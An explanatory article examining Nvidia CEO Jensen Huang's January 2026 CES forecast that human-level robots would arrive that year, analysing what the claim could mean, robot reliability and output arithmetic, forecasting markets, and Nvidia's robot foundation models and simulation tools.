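# Jensen Huang's January 2026 forecast that robots with human-level abilities would arrive that year

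## What Huang said at CES in January 2026

On 6 January 2026 Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the American chipmaker Nvidia, predicted that robots with human-level abilities would arrive that year. He made the forecast in Las Vegas during CES, an annual technology trade show. The 2026 show ran from 6 to 9 January, according to Dawn's *Robots, gadgets and innovations light up the future at CES 2026* (2026), and drew some 130,000 people.

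Nvidia designs graphics processors, chips that do many calculations at once. Their first big market was video games. Researchers later found that the same chips work well for training and running neural networks, and demand from AI companies made Nvidia the world's most valuable company, as Fortune (2026) noted in the week of the show. Huang co-founded the company in 1993 and ran it until he resigned on 12 November 2026, as Nvidia announced that day.

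By CES, Nvidia was betting heavily on *physical AI*, its name for AI that perceives and acts in the physical world, including robots and self-driving cars. *Robots, robotaxis and ‘physical AI’ dominate at CES trade show* (Rigley, 2026) called the phrase the biggest buzzword in the building and defined it fairly narrowly as models that are trained in a virtual environment on computer-generated data and then used in machines. Quartz had earlier quoted Nvidia's own, more demanding definition, under which such models "can understand instructions and autonomously perform complex tasks in the real world".

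The word "autonomously" matters because visitors to a trade show often can't tell whether a robot is acting on its own. *Autonomy* means doing a task with no person steering or correcting the robot, while *teleoperation* means a person controls it from a distance. Many of the machines at CES were *humanoid robots*, which have a roughly human shape, with a torso, two arms and usually two legs. Scientific American's *At CES 2026, AI Leaves the Screen and Enters the Real World* (2026) opens with one of them twitching through a preprogrammed wave for a crowd with phones. Such a wave requires neither a hidden operator nor any understanding of the room. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that LG brought out a household robot that put a towel into a laundry machine on command. Many of the demonstrations depended on human controllers for anything complicated, according to Hum Urdu's *Are human-level robots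 arriving in 2026?* (2026).

### The question session

Huang made his main appearance, a keynote of about two hours, on Monday 5 January, the day before the forecast. GamesBeat's *The AI and gaming world according to Jensen Huang* (2026) counted at least 13 major announcements in it, including new chips and AI models for autonomous vehicles. Axios' *ChatGPT moment for physical AI* (2026) quoted a written statement in which he declared that the ChatGPT moment for physical AI was already "here".

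Huang made the forecast the next day, when he took questions for 90 minutes in a Las Vegas hotel. About 200 journalists and analysts attended, according to the news agency AFP. eNCA and Malay Mail (2026) both published AFP's report under the title *Nvidia CEO praises robots as 'AI immigrants'*, and Malay Mail's version includes a photograph dated 6 January. GamesBeat reported that Huang covered 25 topics without notes or help from other executives. AFP described his off-the-cuff remarks as something of a CES tradition.

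The forecast was an improvised reply, given partway through an hour and a half of discussion about chips, power supply, self-driving cars and the economy. Huang may have been sincere, but he gave the forecast without the definition, slide or at least footnote that usually comes with a prepared keynote claim.

The fullest account is in TechSpot (2026). Asked how long it would take for humanoid robots to reach human-level ability, Huang replied, "This year." Tom's Hardware, a computing publication that had a reporter in the room, also reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says robots could be 'AI immigrants'* (2026) that Huang expected robots with human-level skills "this year".

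Both outlets put only those two words in quotation marks. "Human-level" comes from the question, or from the reporters' paraphrase of it. The paraphrases differ slightly, with TechSpot referring to the ability of humanoid robots and Tom's Hardware to the skills of robots in general. A wheeled machine with two good arms could fit the Tom's Hardware version but not TechSpot's. Neither outlet reports that Huang defined the phrase, and he may have accepted it from the questioner without giving much thought to what it covered.

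A complete transcript would settle how the question was worded, but no free one is publicly available. GamesBeat reserves its full transcripts for paying members. Tom's Hardware says it can't share the full text, and the edited highlights in its *Jensen Huang discusses the economics of inference, power delivery, and more* (2026) leave out the exchange about robots. The version of AFP's story that eNCA carried discusses robots and jobs at length but doesn't include the forecast.

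The remaining evidence is reporters' quotations, which are good but not exact. The outlets printed three slightly different versions of the remark in which Huang called robots "AI immigrants", with robots doing "the kind of work", "the type of work" or simply "work" that people had decided not to do. The differences don't affect the substance, but they show that at least some of the reporters tidied his words. It would therefore be unwise to base an argument on the exact grammar of anything he said that afternoon.

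### Sky News and the reason he gave

The British broadcaster Sky News also reported the forecast, but this report relies on other people's summaries of its story. Particle.news' *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang Touts ‘AI Immigrant’ Robots at CES*, a digest of several outlets' coverage, says Huang told Sky that robots with "human-type capabilities" could arrive in 2026. The same unusual phrase appears in the title of AllMind AI's *Robots with human-type capabilities are coming this year, says Nvidia CEO*, a note for investors that is probably based on Sky's story and may have kept its headline. Hum Urdu's article doesn't name Sky, but it probably shares a source with the investors' note, because it covers the same points in the same order. Both start with self-driving cars as a proof of concept, then describe the new "brain" for robots, and then give a prediction by the head of the robot maker Boston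 Dynamics that factories would adopt the machines around 2028 to 2030.

The summaries leave it unclear whether Sky interviewed Huang separately. Journalists use "told Sky News" both for a private interview and for an answer to their own reporter's question at a crowded press conference. The exchange in Hum Urdu looks very much like the one from the hotel, since in both somebody asks for a timeline and Huang says "This year". But Hum Urdu adds a remark that neither TechSpot nor Tom's Hardware printed, "You're going to see some pretty amazing things," and Huang did talk to more than one audience that week, since the highlights in Tom's Hardware mention an additional session for analysts.

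The forecast would carry more weight if Huang gave the same date twice, to different people. A single reply, given after many other questions, may only have reflected a good mood. On the current evidence, it is safer to assume that several outlets reported the same exchange.

Huang's reason for the forecast also comes through this chain of reports. Hum Urdu paraphrases him as citing the speed at which the technology was advancing. He made a similar argument about data-centre hardware at the press session, where he said that AI models were growing tenfold every year and that standing still for two or three years was too long "considering how fast the technology is moving", as Tom's Hardware quoted him. He was talking about chips, however, and their pace of development may not carry over to robots. He also spoke about longer periods. In remarks to the press the same day on autonomous driving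 and AI computing, he described growth over "the next decade", according to SiliconANGLE.

### What he expected to come first, and last

Huang did not present human-level ability as a single thing that would arrive all at once. He put the skills in an order, which survives in TechSpot's paraphrase:

1. Movement of the whole body. Most humanoid robots at the time still walked with a measured, mechanical gait, and Huang thought progress had been quick enough for those limits to fall first.
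2. Gross movement and grasping, which is to say large motions of the limbs, and closing a hand around an object and holding it.
3. Dexterity, the fine control of objects with the fingers, as in threading a needle, buttoning a shirt or fitting a connector.

Tom's Hardware gives a shorter list in the same order (locomotion, articulation, fine motor skills) but presents these skills as work in progress rather than as a sequence.

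Huang said fine motor skills were "extremely hard" because "building a hand is hard", and so was "the motor technology". These are hardware problems. A robot's hand needs motors that are small enough to fit but still strong, quick and gentle, and better software is no substitute for them.

Huang then talked about touch. According to Tom's Hardware, he pointed out that people rely on touch as well as sight, while "the robot only has eyes" and needs a sense of touch too. TechSpot quotes him in almost the same words, which is good evidence that both outlets were reporting the same remarks. Buttoning a collar shows why touch matters. A person can't see the button and works by feel, while a robot that relies on cameras loses sight of the button as soon as its fingers cover it. Huang said that Nvidia was developing technology in this area and that he knew the rest of the industry was too.

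Nvidia's offerings included Cosmos, a set of AI models that generate realistic virtual environments where developers can train and test robots. TechSpot linked Cosmos directly to the problem of robot hands, saying that a control system could encounter an enormous range of simulated contacts and unusual cases before it moved a real arm. That helps with the software side of the problem, but not with hardware such as fingertip sensors.

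These are large qualifications. With about 51 weeks left in the year, Huang said robots still lacked a sense they needed for fine work. Yet he didn't withdraw the date, and no account includes separate dates for the three steps. He may have meant that all three would be completed in order by December, or that completing the first would be enough to call the robots human-level. According to TechSpot, he also expected robots to start filling jobs that industries can't find workers for once the skills were combined, but he gave no date for that.

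### The headlines

Skye Jacobs's *TechSpot* article reports Huang's order of skills and his remarks on hands, but its headline, "Jensen Huang is calling it: Human-like robots arrive in 2026", leaves out these details and his reservations (Jacobs, 2026). The headline also changes the claim. "Human-level" describes what a robot can do, while "human-like" could just as easily describe its shape, and human-shaped robots were already walking around the exhibition halls.

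Huang said at CES that hands were extremely hard to build, but some shorter accounts of his remarks leave out this caution or attribute doubts only to other people. AllMind AI's headline says the robots are "coming this year", and the note beneath it mentions caveats about autonomy, safety and cost, but not fingers or touch. Hum Urdu's headline asks whether they are coming and answers, "Nvidia's CEO thinks so". Its article openly discusses the remote-controlled demonstrations, but the scepticism is the writer's own, and Huang is presented only as confident. Particle.news likewise says that "others" thought the prediction ambitious.

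Tom's Hardware, which had a reporter present, ran a headline about the "AI immigrants". It reported the forecast in one sentence near the end of the story, directly before the remarks about touch.

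## What "human-level" and "this year" can mean

Huang answered "This year" to a question about "human-level" robots, a term nobody had defined. His forecast is neither true nor false until someone specifies which abilities count, which people the robots have to match, and what counts as arrival. Depending on those choices, such robots either arrived before Huang made the forecast or are well over a decade away.

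"Human-level" could refer to many abilities. *How exposed is work to robotics?* (2026) sorts what robots can do into 16 capabilities in eight domains. Four involve handling objects: grasping, manipulation within the hand, tool use, and work with complex objects. Others cover moving over ground, interpreting contact and force, reasoning about tasks, and communicating with people. At CES, Huang listed only three abilities, all of them physical (whole-body movement, grasping, and dexterity), perhaps because he took reasoning for granted.

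The meaning of "human-level" also depends on which people are the standard. *Human-Level Actuation for Humanoids* (Sunbeam, 2025) says that claims of "human-level" joints and motors are common but rarely come with numbers, and proposes a man of 75 kg and 1.75 m as the standard. Its strength targets scale with body mass, so using a 60 kg person with the same strength per kilogram would lower them by a fifth. Age makes a bigger difference. In October 2025, the median forecasts on Metaculus (2024), a site that pools people's predictions, were March 2027 for machines matching a kindergartner at building with LEGO and July 2041 for a robot that can change a nappy.

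"Arriving" can mean different things. Two speakers in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* disagreed about whether humanoid robots already existed. One said they didn't, and expected 10 to 20 years between a working prototype with all the characteristics of a person and 100 million or more affordable robots. The other pointed out that factories were already making thousands of humanoid robots, though they weren't very useful. Huang's own wording also varied. His written statement for CES said the ChatGPT moment for physical AI was "here", but Fortune noted that he said "nearly here" in the keynote. A year earlier he had said "around the corner".

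"This year" is easier to interpret than "human-level", since it presumably means by 31 December 2026. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who reviews his own predictions every January, dates events as "no earlier than" or "by" a given year. Huang gave a "by" year but didn't specify what would have to happen by then.

### Three readings

On the single-skill reading, the forecast comes true if a robot matches people at one physical skill, such as running. One convincing public performance would be enough. Huang's ordering of the skills, which puts whole-body movement first, supports this reading, as does the promise of "some pretty amazing things" that Hum Urdu reported. But this reading is a weak fit for the question, which was about human-level ability in general.

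On the broad-ability reading, one robot must do most ordinary physical tasks about as fast and reliably as a person, without human help. A set of specialists, each good at one chore, wouldn't count. The robot needn't be on sale. Most people who saw the headlines probably took Huang to mean this, and TechSpot reported that he talked about the separate skills coming together. But this reading fits worst with his caveats about hands and touch. He had also called the physical world "diverse and unpredictable" in the keynote.

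On the in-service reading, the forecast is correct if customers can obtain robots that do a person's work at about a person's rate. Huang's remarks on labour shortages support this reading, but he attached no date to them. They included his wish for "AI immigrants" to help on "manufacturing floors", which Malay Mail reported. In March 2025 he had said that humanoid robots were less than five years from wide use in factories, according to Bonik Barta's *Humanoid robot revolution is closer than you think*. That timeline is compatible with the in-service reading if the first useful robots went to work in 2026 and wide use came a few years later.

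Huang wanted humanoids to go to factories first because the setting is "much more guard-railed" and the use "much more specific", as Tech.co's *Humanoid Workforce Robots Less Than Five Years Away, Says Nvidia Boss* quoted him. A robot that does one job in one kind of building could therefore satisfy the in-service reading but fail the broad-ability reading. Conversely, a robot could have broad abilities but exist only in its maker's laboratory.

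### Six ways to match a person

A robot can match a person in skill, breadth, speed, reliability, autonomy or cost, and it can be far ahead in one of these while lagging in the rest.

Skill is the ability to do the thing at all, with enough strength and precision. Even this is easy to overstate. A motor may produce high torque, or turning force, when the joint barely moves, and high speed when nothing resists it, but a person pushing off for a step needs both at once. Sunbeam's test credits a robot joint only where it meets both human torque and human power (torque multiplied by the speed of rotation) at the same angle and speed. It gives most weight to the positions in which people do most of their work. In level walking, the ankle does that work while turning at 8 to 12 radians per second, so a robot ankle gets no credit for being strong at a standstill. The test also measures how long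 the joint can keep going before it overheats.

Breadth is the range of tasks and surroundings in which a robot's skill holds up. *Physical AI* (2026), a technical overview of the field, distinguishes generality from higher performance on the same tasks. It proposes describing breadth by the physical variation a robot can handle, such as different rooms, objects and surfaces. In *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain (2026) call this transfer and consider it the main bottleneck. Their assessment, for the research group Epoch AI, found that most demonstrations showed robots tuned to specific tasks in specific settings.

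Speed and reliability trade off, because almost anyone makes fewer mistakes by slowing down. Rivière and Denain found that robots typically took three to ten times as long as people. They also argue that slowness matters less at home, where the owner can leave the robot to work unattended, and that a warehouse robot can have a narrow range of skills but must make few errors.

Autonomy determines how much of the work a robot does without human help, and cost determines whether anyone will use it. In March 2025 Huang guessed that renting a robot would cost about $100,000, presumably for a year, and called that "pretty good economics". Whether he was right depends on how much work the robot does for that price.

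The list above may need more than six items. Deepu Talla, who runs Nvidia's robotics business, told reporters in Seoul in November 2026 that robots had five hurdles to clear before makers could deploy them by the million, as Kwon (2026) reported for the Korean news site iNews24. Three of them, accuracy across tasks, reliability under repetition and economics, are already on the list in some form. The other two are safety and people's unease around robots. No employer would want a heavy robot near staff if it fell over once a month, even if its work was otherwise excellent.

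### Three awkward robots

Suppose that a robot outruns every person alive but can't open a jar. It satisfies the single-skill reading but fails the broad-ability reading. It also fails the in-service reading, since few jobs consist of running fast in a straight line. Its speed is also little evidence that it will learn to open jars. Rivière and Denain point out that a robot crossing a room can be 10 cm off course without harm, but the same error when it reaches for a glass would make it break the glass or miss it.

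Suppose a robot cooks a decent omelette while a person in another room controls its arms. This shows that its arms, hands and cameras are good enough for omelettes, which is informative because Huang had named hands as the hard part. But the robot has shown no cooking ability of its own, so it fails the single-skill and broad-ability readings. It also fails the in-service reading, though less obviously, because the customer gets an omelette but a person still does the work. *Which Company will be the first to sell 100.000 humanoid robots*..., a question on Manifold, where people bet play money on future events, requires robots that do at least five household tasks "out of the box" and operate independently. Its creator took the same view and ruled out NEO, a home humanoid from the company 1X, because people controlled it remotely much of the time.

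Partial help is harder to judge. Rivière and Denain report Loki Robotics' claim that its cleaning robots worked eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices, with human operators taking over in many unusual cases. Amazon's Vulcan, a warehouse arm, calls for a person only in the rare cases where it can't handle an item. *Physical AI* argues that generality doesn't mean freedom from human help, which seems fair, since people often need help from colleagues too. The in-service reading depends on how much human time goes into each hour of robot work. Having one operator per robot saves no labour, but an operator who covers fifty robots is more like a foreman. The broad-ability reading allows no help.

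The industrial arm is the most troublesome of the three. Rivière and Denain describe an arm made by the Japanese company FANUC that welds the same joint on a car frame thousands of times. If it does so faster and more evenly than any human welder, it meets the single-skill reading. It arguably meets the in-service reading too, since a car maker can buy one to replace a welder. Such arms were in use decades before CES 2026.

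A forecast that something will arrive this year implies that it hadn't arrived by last year, which rules out the welding arm. The single-skill reading therefore requires a skill at which robots still trailed people at the start of 2026, and the in-service reading requires work that fixed, preprogrammed machines couldn't already do. Restricting the forecast to humanoid robots, as TechSpot's version of the question does, would also exclude the arm, but only because of its shape.

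### Reliability and output

A short demonstration usually shows a few steps of a task, while ordinary work requires many in a row. If each step succeeds with probability p and any failure spoils the task, a task of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ.

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

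A robot that handles each plate or fork correctly 99 times in 100 will get through a dishwasher load of 50 items without a mistake only about six times in ten (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61). To do so 95% of the time, it needs a success rate of 99.9% per item (0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95), which means making one-tenth as many errors.

The formula assumes that failures are independent and final, but in practice they often aren't. Suppose the robot with a 99% success rate per item detects nine out of ten of its failures and retries each of those once. Its success rate per item rises to 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.99, or about 99.9%, and it finishes about 95% of loads. That is about the same improvement as making a tenth as many mistakes without retrying. Retrying doesn't help when a mistake can't be undone, such as dropping a glass. Rivière and Denain single out cooking as a task where timing makes errors unrecoverable.

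For paid work the more useful figure is output relative to a person:

output = speed × success rate × uptime

A robot that works at half human speed, succeeds 95% of the time and is available for 90% of a person's working time delivers 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.43, of a person's output. At Huang's rental price of $100,000, one person's output would cost more than $230,000.

Working longer hours can make up for a robot's slowness, up to a point. In an hour-long demonstration that Rivière and Denain reviewed, a humanoid from the company Figure handled packages at about a quarter of an average worker's speed, with 95% accuracy, so its hourly output was about 0.24 of the worker's (0.25 × 0.95). If it worked 20 hours a day to a person's eight, or 2.5 times as long, its daily output would be 0.59 of the worker's. A napkin-folding robot from DYNA Robotics ran at roughly 60% of human speed with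 a success rate of 99.4%. At 20 hours a day, its output would be about 1.5 times a person's.

Rivière and Denain say that a 20-hour day compensates for a robot's slowness, but on these figures it fully compensates only when the robot is at most 2.5 times slower than a person. Most of the robots they describe are slower than that. A warehouse that already runs day and night with three shifts of people would gain nothing from the robot's longer day.

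The speed figure is also somewhat doubtful. DYNA's robot folded a little over 850 napkins in 24 hours, or about one every 100 seconds. If that is 60% of human speed, the human in the comparison took about a minute per napkin. That seems slow, though the folds may have been elaborate.

The output formula also counts a failure only as undone work, leaving out any human time needed to deal with it. If a robot attempts 100 items an hour, fails on five and needs a person for three minutes each time, it uses 15 minutes of human labour every hour.

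Showing that a robot rarely fails takes many trials. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − f)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5%, the usual threshold in statistics, when f is about 3/n. So 300 trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 1%, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 such trials. By the same standard, a single successful demonstration rules out only success rates below 5%, and only if the company didn't film several attempts and release the best.

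### Coffee and other tests

The best-known test of general physical ability comes from Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. *The robot coffee test* (Gunz, 2026) dates it to 2007, when Wozniak predicted that a robot would "never" be able to make a cup of coffee. To pass, a robot must enter an unfamiliar house, find the kitchen, work out which tools and ingredients it needs, and make the coffee. Nearly all the difficulty comes from the house being unfamiliar, since vending machines can already make coffee.

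Robots have passed parts of the coffee test. In 2025, The Engineer reported, a University of Edinburgh team presented a robotic arm with seven joints that takes spoken instructions, works out how to open drawers with unfamiliar mechanisms to look for a mug, and then measures and mixes the coffee. But an arm by itself can't walk into a house and look for the kitchen. Memo, a wheeled robot from Sunday Robotics, can move around, and TechSpot described it making espresso in a kitchen in Mountain View, including tamping the grounds. That kitchen was the setting for its demonstration and probably not new to it.

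Roboticist Benjie Holson proposed a set of harder hand tasks, involving doorknobs, eggs, shirt buttons and keys, under the name "Humanoid Olympic Games". Scientific American reported that robots were performing them within months. The company Physical Intelligence trained its robots on the events, using under nine hours of practice data for most of them, and its average success rate was around 52%, according to Rivière and Denain. Its robot turned a key about five times slower than a person and never tried a lock outside the demonstrations. This progress suggests the field is moving quickly, but once a list of tasks is public, a company can train for each one, so passing demonstrates several single skills rather than breadth.

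A test can guard against this by changing the conditions after practice. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gives an AI model control of a simulated humanoid for ten household and industrial tasks. The model practises each task five times and may keep only its notes and code. Its score comes from ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and task details. This measures transfer much better than having a robot make a single cup of coffee, although a simulated kitchen is easier to work in than a real one.

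Another approach is to grade robots on a scale. *A Survey* (2025), a review of how robots learn from simulators, defines levels up to IR-L4, where a robot has full autonomy, copes with any environment, and shows innovation and "advanced social intelligence". Many people who are competent at their jobs might not meet that standard. The scale also groups together abilities that a robot could have separately, so it has no natural place for a robot that has excellent manual skills but converses badly.

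### What forecasters expect

Forecasting platforms must specify what would settle a question, so their criteria are useful here even when few people have bet. Manifold's *Will a robot be created that is capable of passing Steve Wozniak's*... turns the coffee test into a checklist, with a deadline at the end of 2028. The robot has 20 minutes and must cope with obstacles and different lighting, operate the appliances it finds, and adjust to whatever equipment the house has. One success is enough, but somebody must publish a report of the attempt. Traders put the chance at 56% in November 2025, and it later rose to 73%, though only about 20 people had taken part.

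*Will a reliable and general household robot be developed before January 1st, 2030?*, also on Manifold, comes much closer to the broad-ability reading and had 640 traders. The robot must complete at least five kinds of chore, such as laundry, dishwashing and cooking, in a variety of homes, with results at least as good as most people's. It may make an error that needs a person to fix it no more than 5% of the time, which for a chore of 50 steps means a success rate of about 99.9% per step. But it may take up to five times as long as a person. There is no limit on price, and traders have argued in the comments over whether the robot has to be on sale.

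In December 2025, a month before Huang spoke, the traders saw a 49% chance that a slow version of the broad-ability robot would exist four years later, so they can't have thought a full-speed one likely in 2026. The Metaculus forecasters were more cautious, with a median date of August 2032 for a general household robot.

Opinion did shift during 2026 on another Metaculus question, about whether a general-purpose robot that can learn new tasks from video will sell for under $20,000 before 2030. The forecast rose from 45% in October 2025 to 74% in July 2026. The site's list of reasons for a higher estimate includes low Chinese prices, progress in learning from video, and "resolution criteria uncertainties". The last reason suggests that some forecasters thought loose wording made a "yes" more likely.

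A prediction market with a 2026 deadline set a lower standard. Solflare's *Tesla Optimus released this year?* pays out if Tesla's Optimus "or another humanoid robot" is on sale to the general public before 31 December. The rules don't require the robot to have any particular abilities. In June 2026 the market gave this a 17% chance, even though Rivière and Denain had reported prices in February for two other humanoids, $13,500 for the Unitree G1 and $20,000 for NEO. The rules name Tesla as the source for verifying the outcome, and traders seem to have been betting on Optimus alone.

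## The argument from the speed of technical progress

Huang's only stated reason for his date, as Hum Urdu reported it, was the speed of technical progress. Speed alone doesn't give an arrival date, but Huang and his colleagues said enough around that time to reconstruct a fuller argument with four premises:

1. AI models now supply a general "robot brain" that can run many kinds of robot.
2. Simulation and generated video can replace scarce robot data.
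3. Progress will continue at its recent pace.
4. Robot bodies are good enough.

Huang stated only some of this himself. The part about the "robot brain" comes from Rev Lebaredian, Nvidia's vice president of simulation technology, according to web summaries of the Sky News report such as *Robots with human-type capabilities may appear this year, says Nvidia CEO*. Huang made a similar point in Nvidia's press release of 5 January 2026, where he credited breakthroughs in models that "understand the real world, reason and plan actions".

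Huang made the claim about data himself. In his keynote, which the transcription company Rev published as *NVIDIA at CES 2026* (2026), he called data for physical AI "quite scarce" and said that researchers had "transformed what used to be compute into data". He also made the claim about the speed of recent progress, but nobody quotes him as saying that this speed would hold until December. The argument needs that premise, so it is added here. The premise about bodies is also added here, although people at CES did remark that robots moved better than before.

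### How a robot foundation model works

A *robot foundation model* is a large neural network that developers train on many robots and tasks and then adapt to particular ones. Nvidia's family of them is called GR00T, and *GR00T N1* (2025) introduced its basic design. The GR00T models of January 2026 were *vision-language-action models*, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Given the instruction "pick up the cup", such a model works in a loop:

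1. Cameras on the robot take pictures. A vision-language model, which has already learned from large amounts of images and text, converts the pictures and the instruction into a long list of numbers. These encode, among other things, which object is the cup and where it is.
2. The robot adds the current angles of its own joints.
3. An action network starts with random numbers and refines them in several passes into a short sequence of movements, called a chunk.
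4. Software turns the chunk into joint commands.
5. The motors move, the cameras take new pictures, and the loop starts again.

The conversion to joint commands varies between robots. *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Nvidia, used a robot with 22 movable joints in each hand. The network outputs a target angle for each finger joint, but for the arms it outputs only the change in the wrist's position and orientation. A conventional controller then calculates how each arm's seven joints must turn to produce that change.

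The network learns mostly by imitation. A person demonstrates the task, and training adjusts the network until its movements resemble the person's. Simply averaging the demonstrations would fail. If half the demonstrators reach around the left side of a bottle and half around the right, the average path goes straight into the bottle. Zheng and colleagues avoid this with a method called flow matching. Let *a* be a demonstrated chunk of movements and *ε* a chunk of random noise. Training mixes them in a proportion τ between 0 and 1:

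x = τa + (1 − τ)ε

The network receives x along with the images, the instruction and the joint angles. It is trained to predict a − ε, the direction from the noise ε to the demonstrated movement a, by minimizing the squared error. When controlling the robot, it starts from pure noise and follows its own predictions in small steps until it reaches a usable movement, which will go left or right but not through the middle.

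A well-known weakness of imitation is that a small error can put the robot's hand in a position that no demonstration covered, leaving the network with no example of what to do next. Trial and error, or *reinforcement learning*, helps with this. The robot attempts the task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the movements that led to high scores more likely. Developers usually do this in simulation, where mistakes break nothing and thousands of copies of the robot can practise at once. Many robots learned to walk this way.

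### What Nvidia released in January 2026

Nvidia's January release covered most of this process, from making data to testing the result.

| Part | What it does |
|---|---|
| Cosmos Predict 2.5 | Generates video of what could happen next, from a picture or a description |
| Cosmos Transfer 2.5 | Turns the plain output of a simulator into realistic video, with different lighting, materials or surroundings |
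| Cosmos Reason 2 | Looks at images or video and reasons in words about what is happening and what to do |
| Isaac GR00T N1.6 | Outputs movements for a humanoid's whole body, and uses Cosmos Reason to interpret the scene |
| Isaac Lab-Arena | Tests a trained model on many simulated tasks, including established benchmarks |

Only GR00T controls a robot. The two video generators produce training material, and Isaac Lab-Arena is used for testing. Nvidia published the models openly so that robot makers could skip the most expensive stage of training. It described the goal as "generalist-specialist" robots that can quickly learn many tasks, which is more modest than "human-level".

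To teach a humanoid to pick up a cup, a company might have an operator steer it through the task 50 times while the robot records its camera images and joint angles. Collecting data this way is slow. Fox Business (2025) reported in *Nvidia CEO* that Huang had explained the problem at CES in January 2025. He said car makers can easily collect examples of driving because people drive all the time, but demonstrations for humanoids are "rather laborious". He wanted to turn hundreds or thousands of demonstrations into "millions of synthetically generated motions".

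Developers can multiply the 50 demonstrations in a physics simulator. Software moves the simulated cup, shifts the recorded path of the hand to match, and keeps the attempts that succeed. Cosmos Transfer can then show the same movement on a marble worktop or a cluttered desk. Developers can also generate demonstrations with a video model, a method Nvidia's developer site calls DreamGen. They adapt the model to footage of their robot and use it to generate clips of the robot picking up cups in new places. The clips contain no motor commands, so another network estimates which joint movements would have produced each change from frame to frame. Cosmos Reason can help remove clips in which a finger passes through the handle.

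The company trains GR00T N1.6 on the real and synthetic examples together, tests it on a thousand simulated cups in Isaac Lab-Arena, and then has the real robot reach for a real cup. Any failures at that point show which examples the training lacked.

Nvidia had replaced most of these parts by December 2026. It released Cosmos 3 in June (PYMNTS, *Nvidia Ships the Foundation Model Physical AI Has Been Waiting For*, 2026) and Cosmos 3.5 in October (Briski, *NVIDIA Open Models Advance Europe’s Sovereign Intelligence Across Industries*, 2026). It also published a reference design for a humanoid in October (Rojas, *NVIDIA expands Isaac robotics platform with new humanoid reference design*, 2026). GR00T N1.7 followed N1.6, and Nvidia announced GR00T 2 on 9 November.

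Unlike its predecessors, GR00T 2 is a *world action model*, which predicts the robot's movements and the next camera images together. To push a part into a slot, the model has to predict how the arm will move and what the part will do when it touches the slot. Yi Yuqin (2026) explains in the Chinese outlet Huxiu that a model that predicts images can learn from ordinary video of people, which contains no robot commands but does show what happens when a hand moves an object.

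### Is the brain general?

A robot that needs new training for every task isn't very general. Even after pretraining on more than 20,000 hours of human video, Zheng and colleagues gave their robot 100 demonstrations for most of its tasks, and a person wouldn't need that many to use an unfamiliar pair of tongs.

The number of demonstrations needed fell quickly during 2026. In *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026), Nvidia reported that GR00T 2 succeeded in 71% of attempts across 50 tasks after one demonstration of each, and in 95% after five. According to Yi, the five demonstrations required less than three minutes of material per task. With no demonstrations, Docca reported that the model completed 40 of the 50 tasks at least once, while Yi put its average success rate at 40%. These figures are compatible, but the average success rate is the better guide to what the robot can do unaided.

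The software that controls robots is also becoming less tied to one body. Google DeepMind (2026) announced in July that its Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 could adapt to a completely new robot with a few hours of data. General-purpose AI models that weren't built for robots have started to control them as well. Yi reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 74.8% on a robot benchmark called RoboLab-120, but took 18.56 seconds for each round of computation. The fast version of GR00T 2 predicts a set of movements in about 0.124 seconds. Yi also described a setup in which a slower reasoning model plans and checks the work while GR00T 2 carries it out.

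The premise was poorly supported in January but much better supported by November. However, the biggest improvement was in how quickly robots learn, and a robot that learns quickly can still be unable to do most jobs when it first arrives.

### Can simulation replace contact with real objects?

The usual objection to synthetic data is the *sim-to-real gap*, the loss of performance when a skill learned in simulation is used on a real robot. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, explained its cause in a 2025 editorial for *Science Robotics*, *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*. Handling an object involves changing contacts, tiny deformations, and friction that depends on microscopic features of the surface. These are very hard to measure, and an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass. Goldberg accepts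 that simulation works well for robots that fly or walk.

The cup shows the difficulty. Suppose that two fingers squeeze it from opposite sides, each with force N. Friction will hold the cup up if

2μN ≥ mg

where μ measures how well the fingers grip the surface, m is the cup's mass and g is gravity. For a 300 g cup and μ = 0.5, each finger must press with at least 2.9 newtons. If the real cup is wet and μ is 0.3, the minimum is 4.9 newtons. A robot that has learned to press with 3.5 newtons never drops the cup in simulation and always drops it in the kitchen.

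Developers often respond by varying the simulated friction, so that the robot learns a grip that works across the whole range. But keeping the cup from slipping at μ = 0.2 takes 7.4 newtons, which might crush a paper cup. A better solution is to press lightly and tighten the grip when the cup starts to slip, but that requires the sense of touch that Huang said was missing.

Nvidia acknowledges the gap on its DreamGen page, which mentions it as a drawback of conventional simulation and offers generated video as the alternative. Generated video avoids the need to write down the physics by hand, but it has a version of the same weakness. A clip can look right even if the forces in it would be wrong, and cameras don't record force.

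Nvidia has also been improving its physics simulation. Docca reports that Isaac Lab 3.0, the November version of its training software, can model cables, cloth and hands with many joints using a physics engine called Newton, and that a company called MicroAGI is using these tools to train a robot arm to swap Ethernet cables. This is progress on the kind of contact that Goldberg had in mind. Nvidia says that, on a test of dexterity, the new software trains robots up to 2.5 times as fast as the old version, but that figure doesn't measure how much of their skill carries over to real hardware.

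### The 100,000-year data gap

Goldberg's editorial is better known for its estimate that a person would need on the order of 100,000 years to read and view the material used to train a large vision-language model. The largest set of robot data collected by remote control amounted to about one year. At that rate, he wrote, a robot trained on as much data as ChatGPT would be ready in 100,000 years.

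Goldberg meant this as a provocation. He believes that general-purpose robots will come, but questions how soon. The Robot Report presented his work as a reply to technology leaders, including Huang and Elon Musk, who expected very capable humanoids within a few years. He repeated the argument in *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap* (Goldberg and Euchner, 2026), an interview published two weeks after Huang's forecast.

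The estimate has aged quickly, as the table shows. It converts hours to years of round-the-clock recording.

| Collection | Hours | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Largest remote-control set in Goldberg's editorial | about 8,800 | 1 |
| Human video in *EgoScale*, February 2026 | 20,854 | 2.4 |
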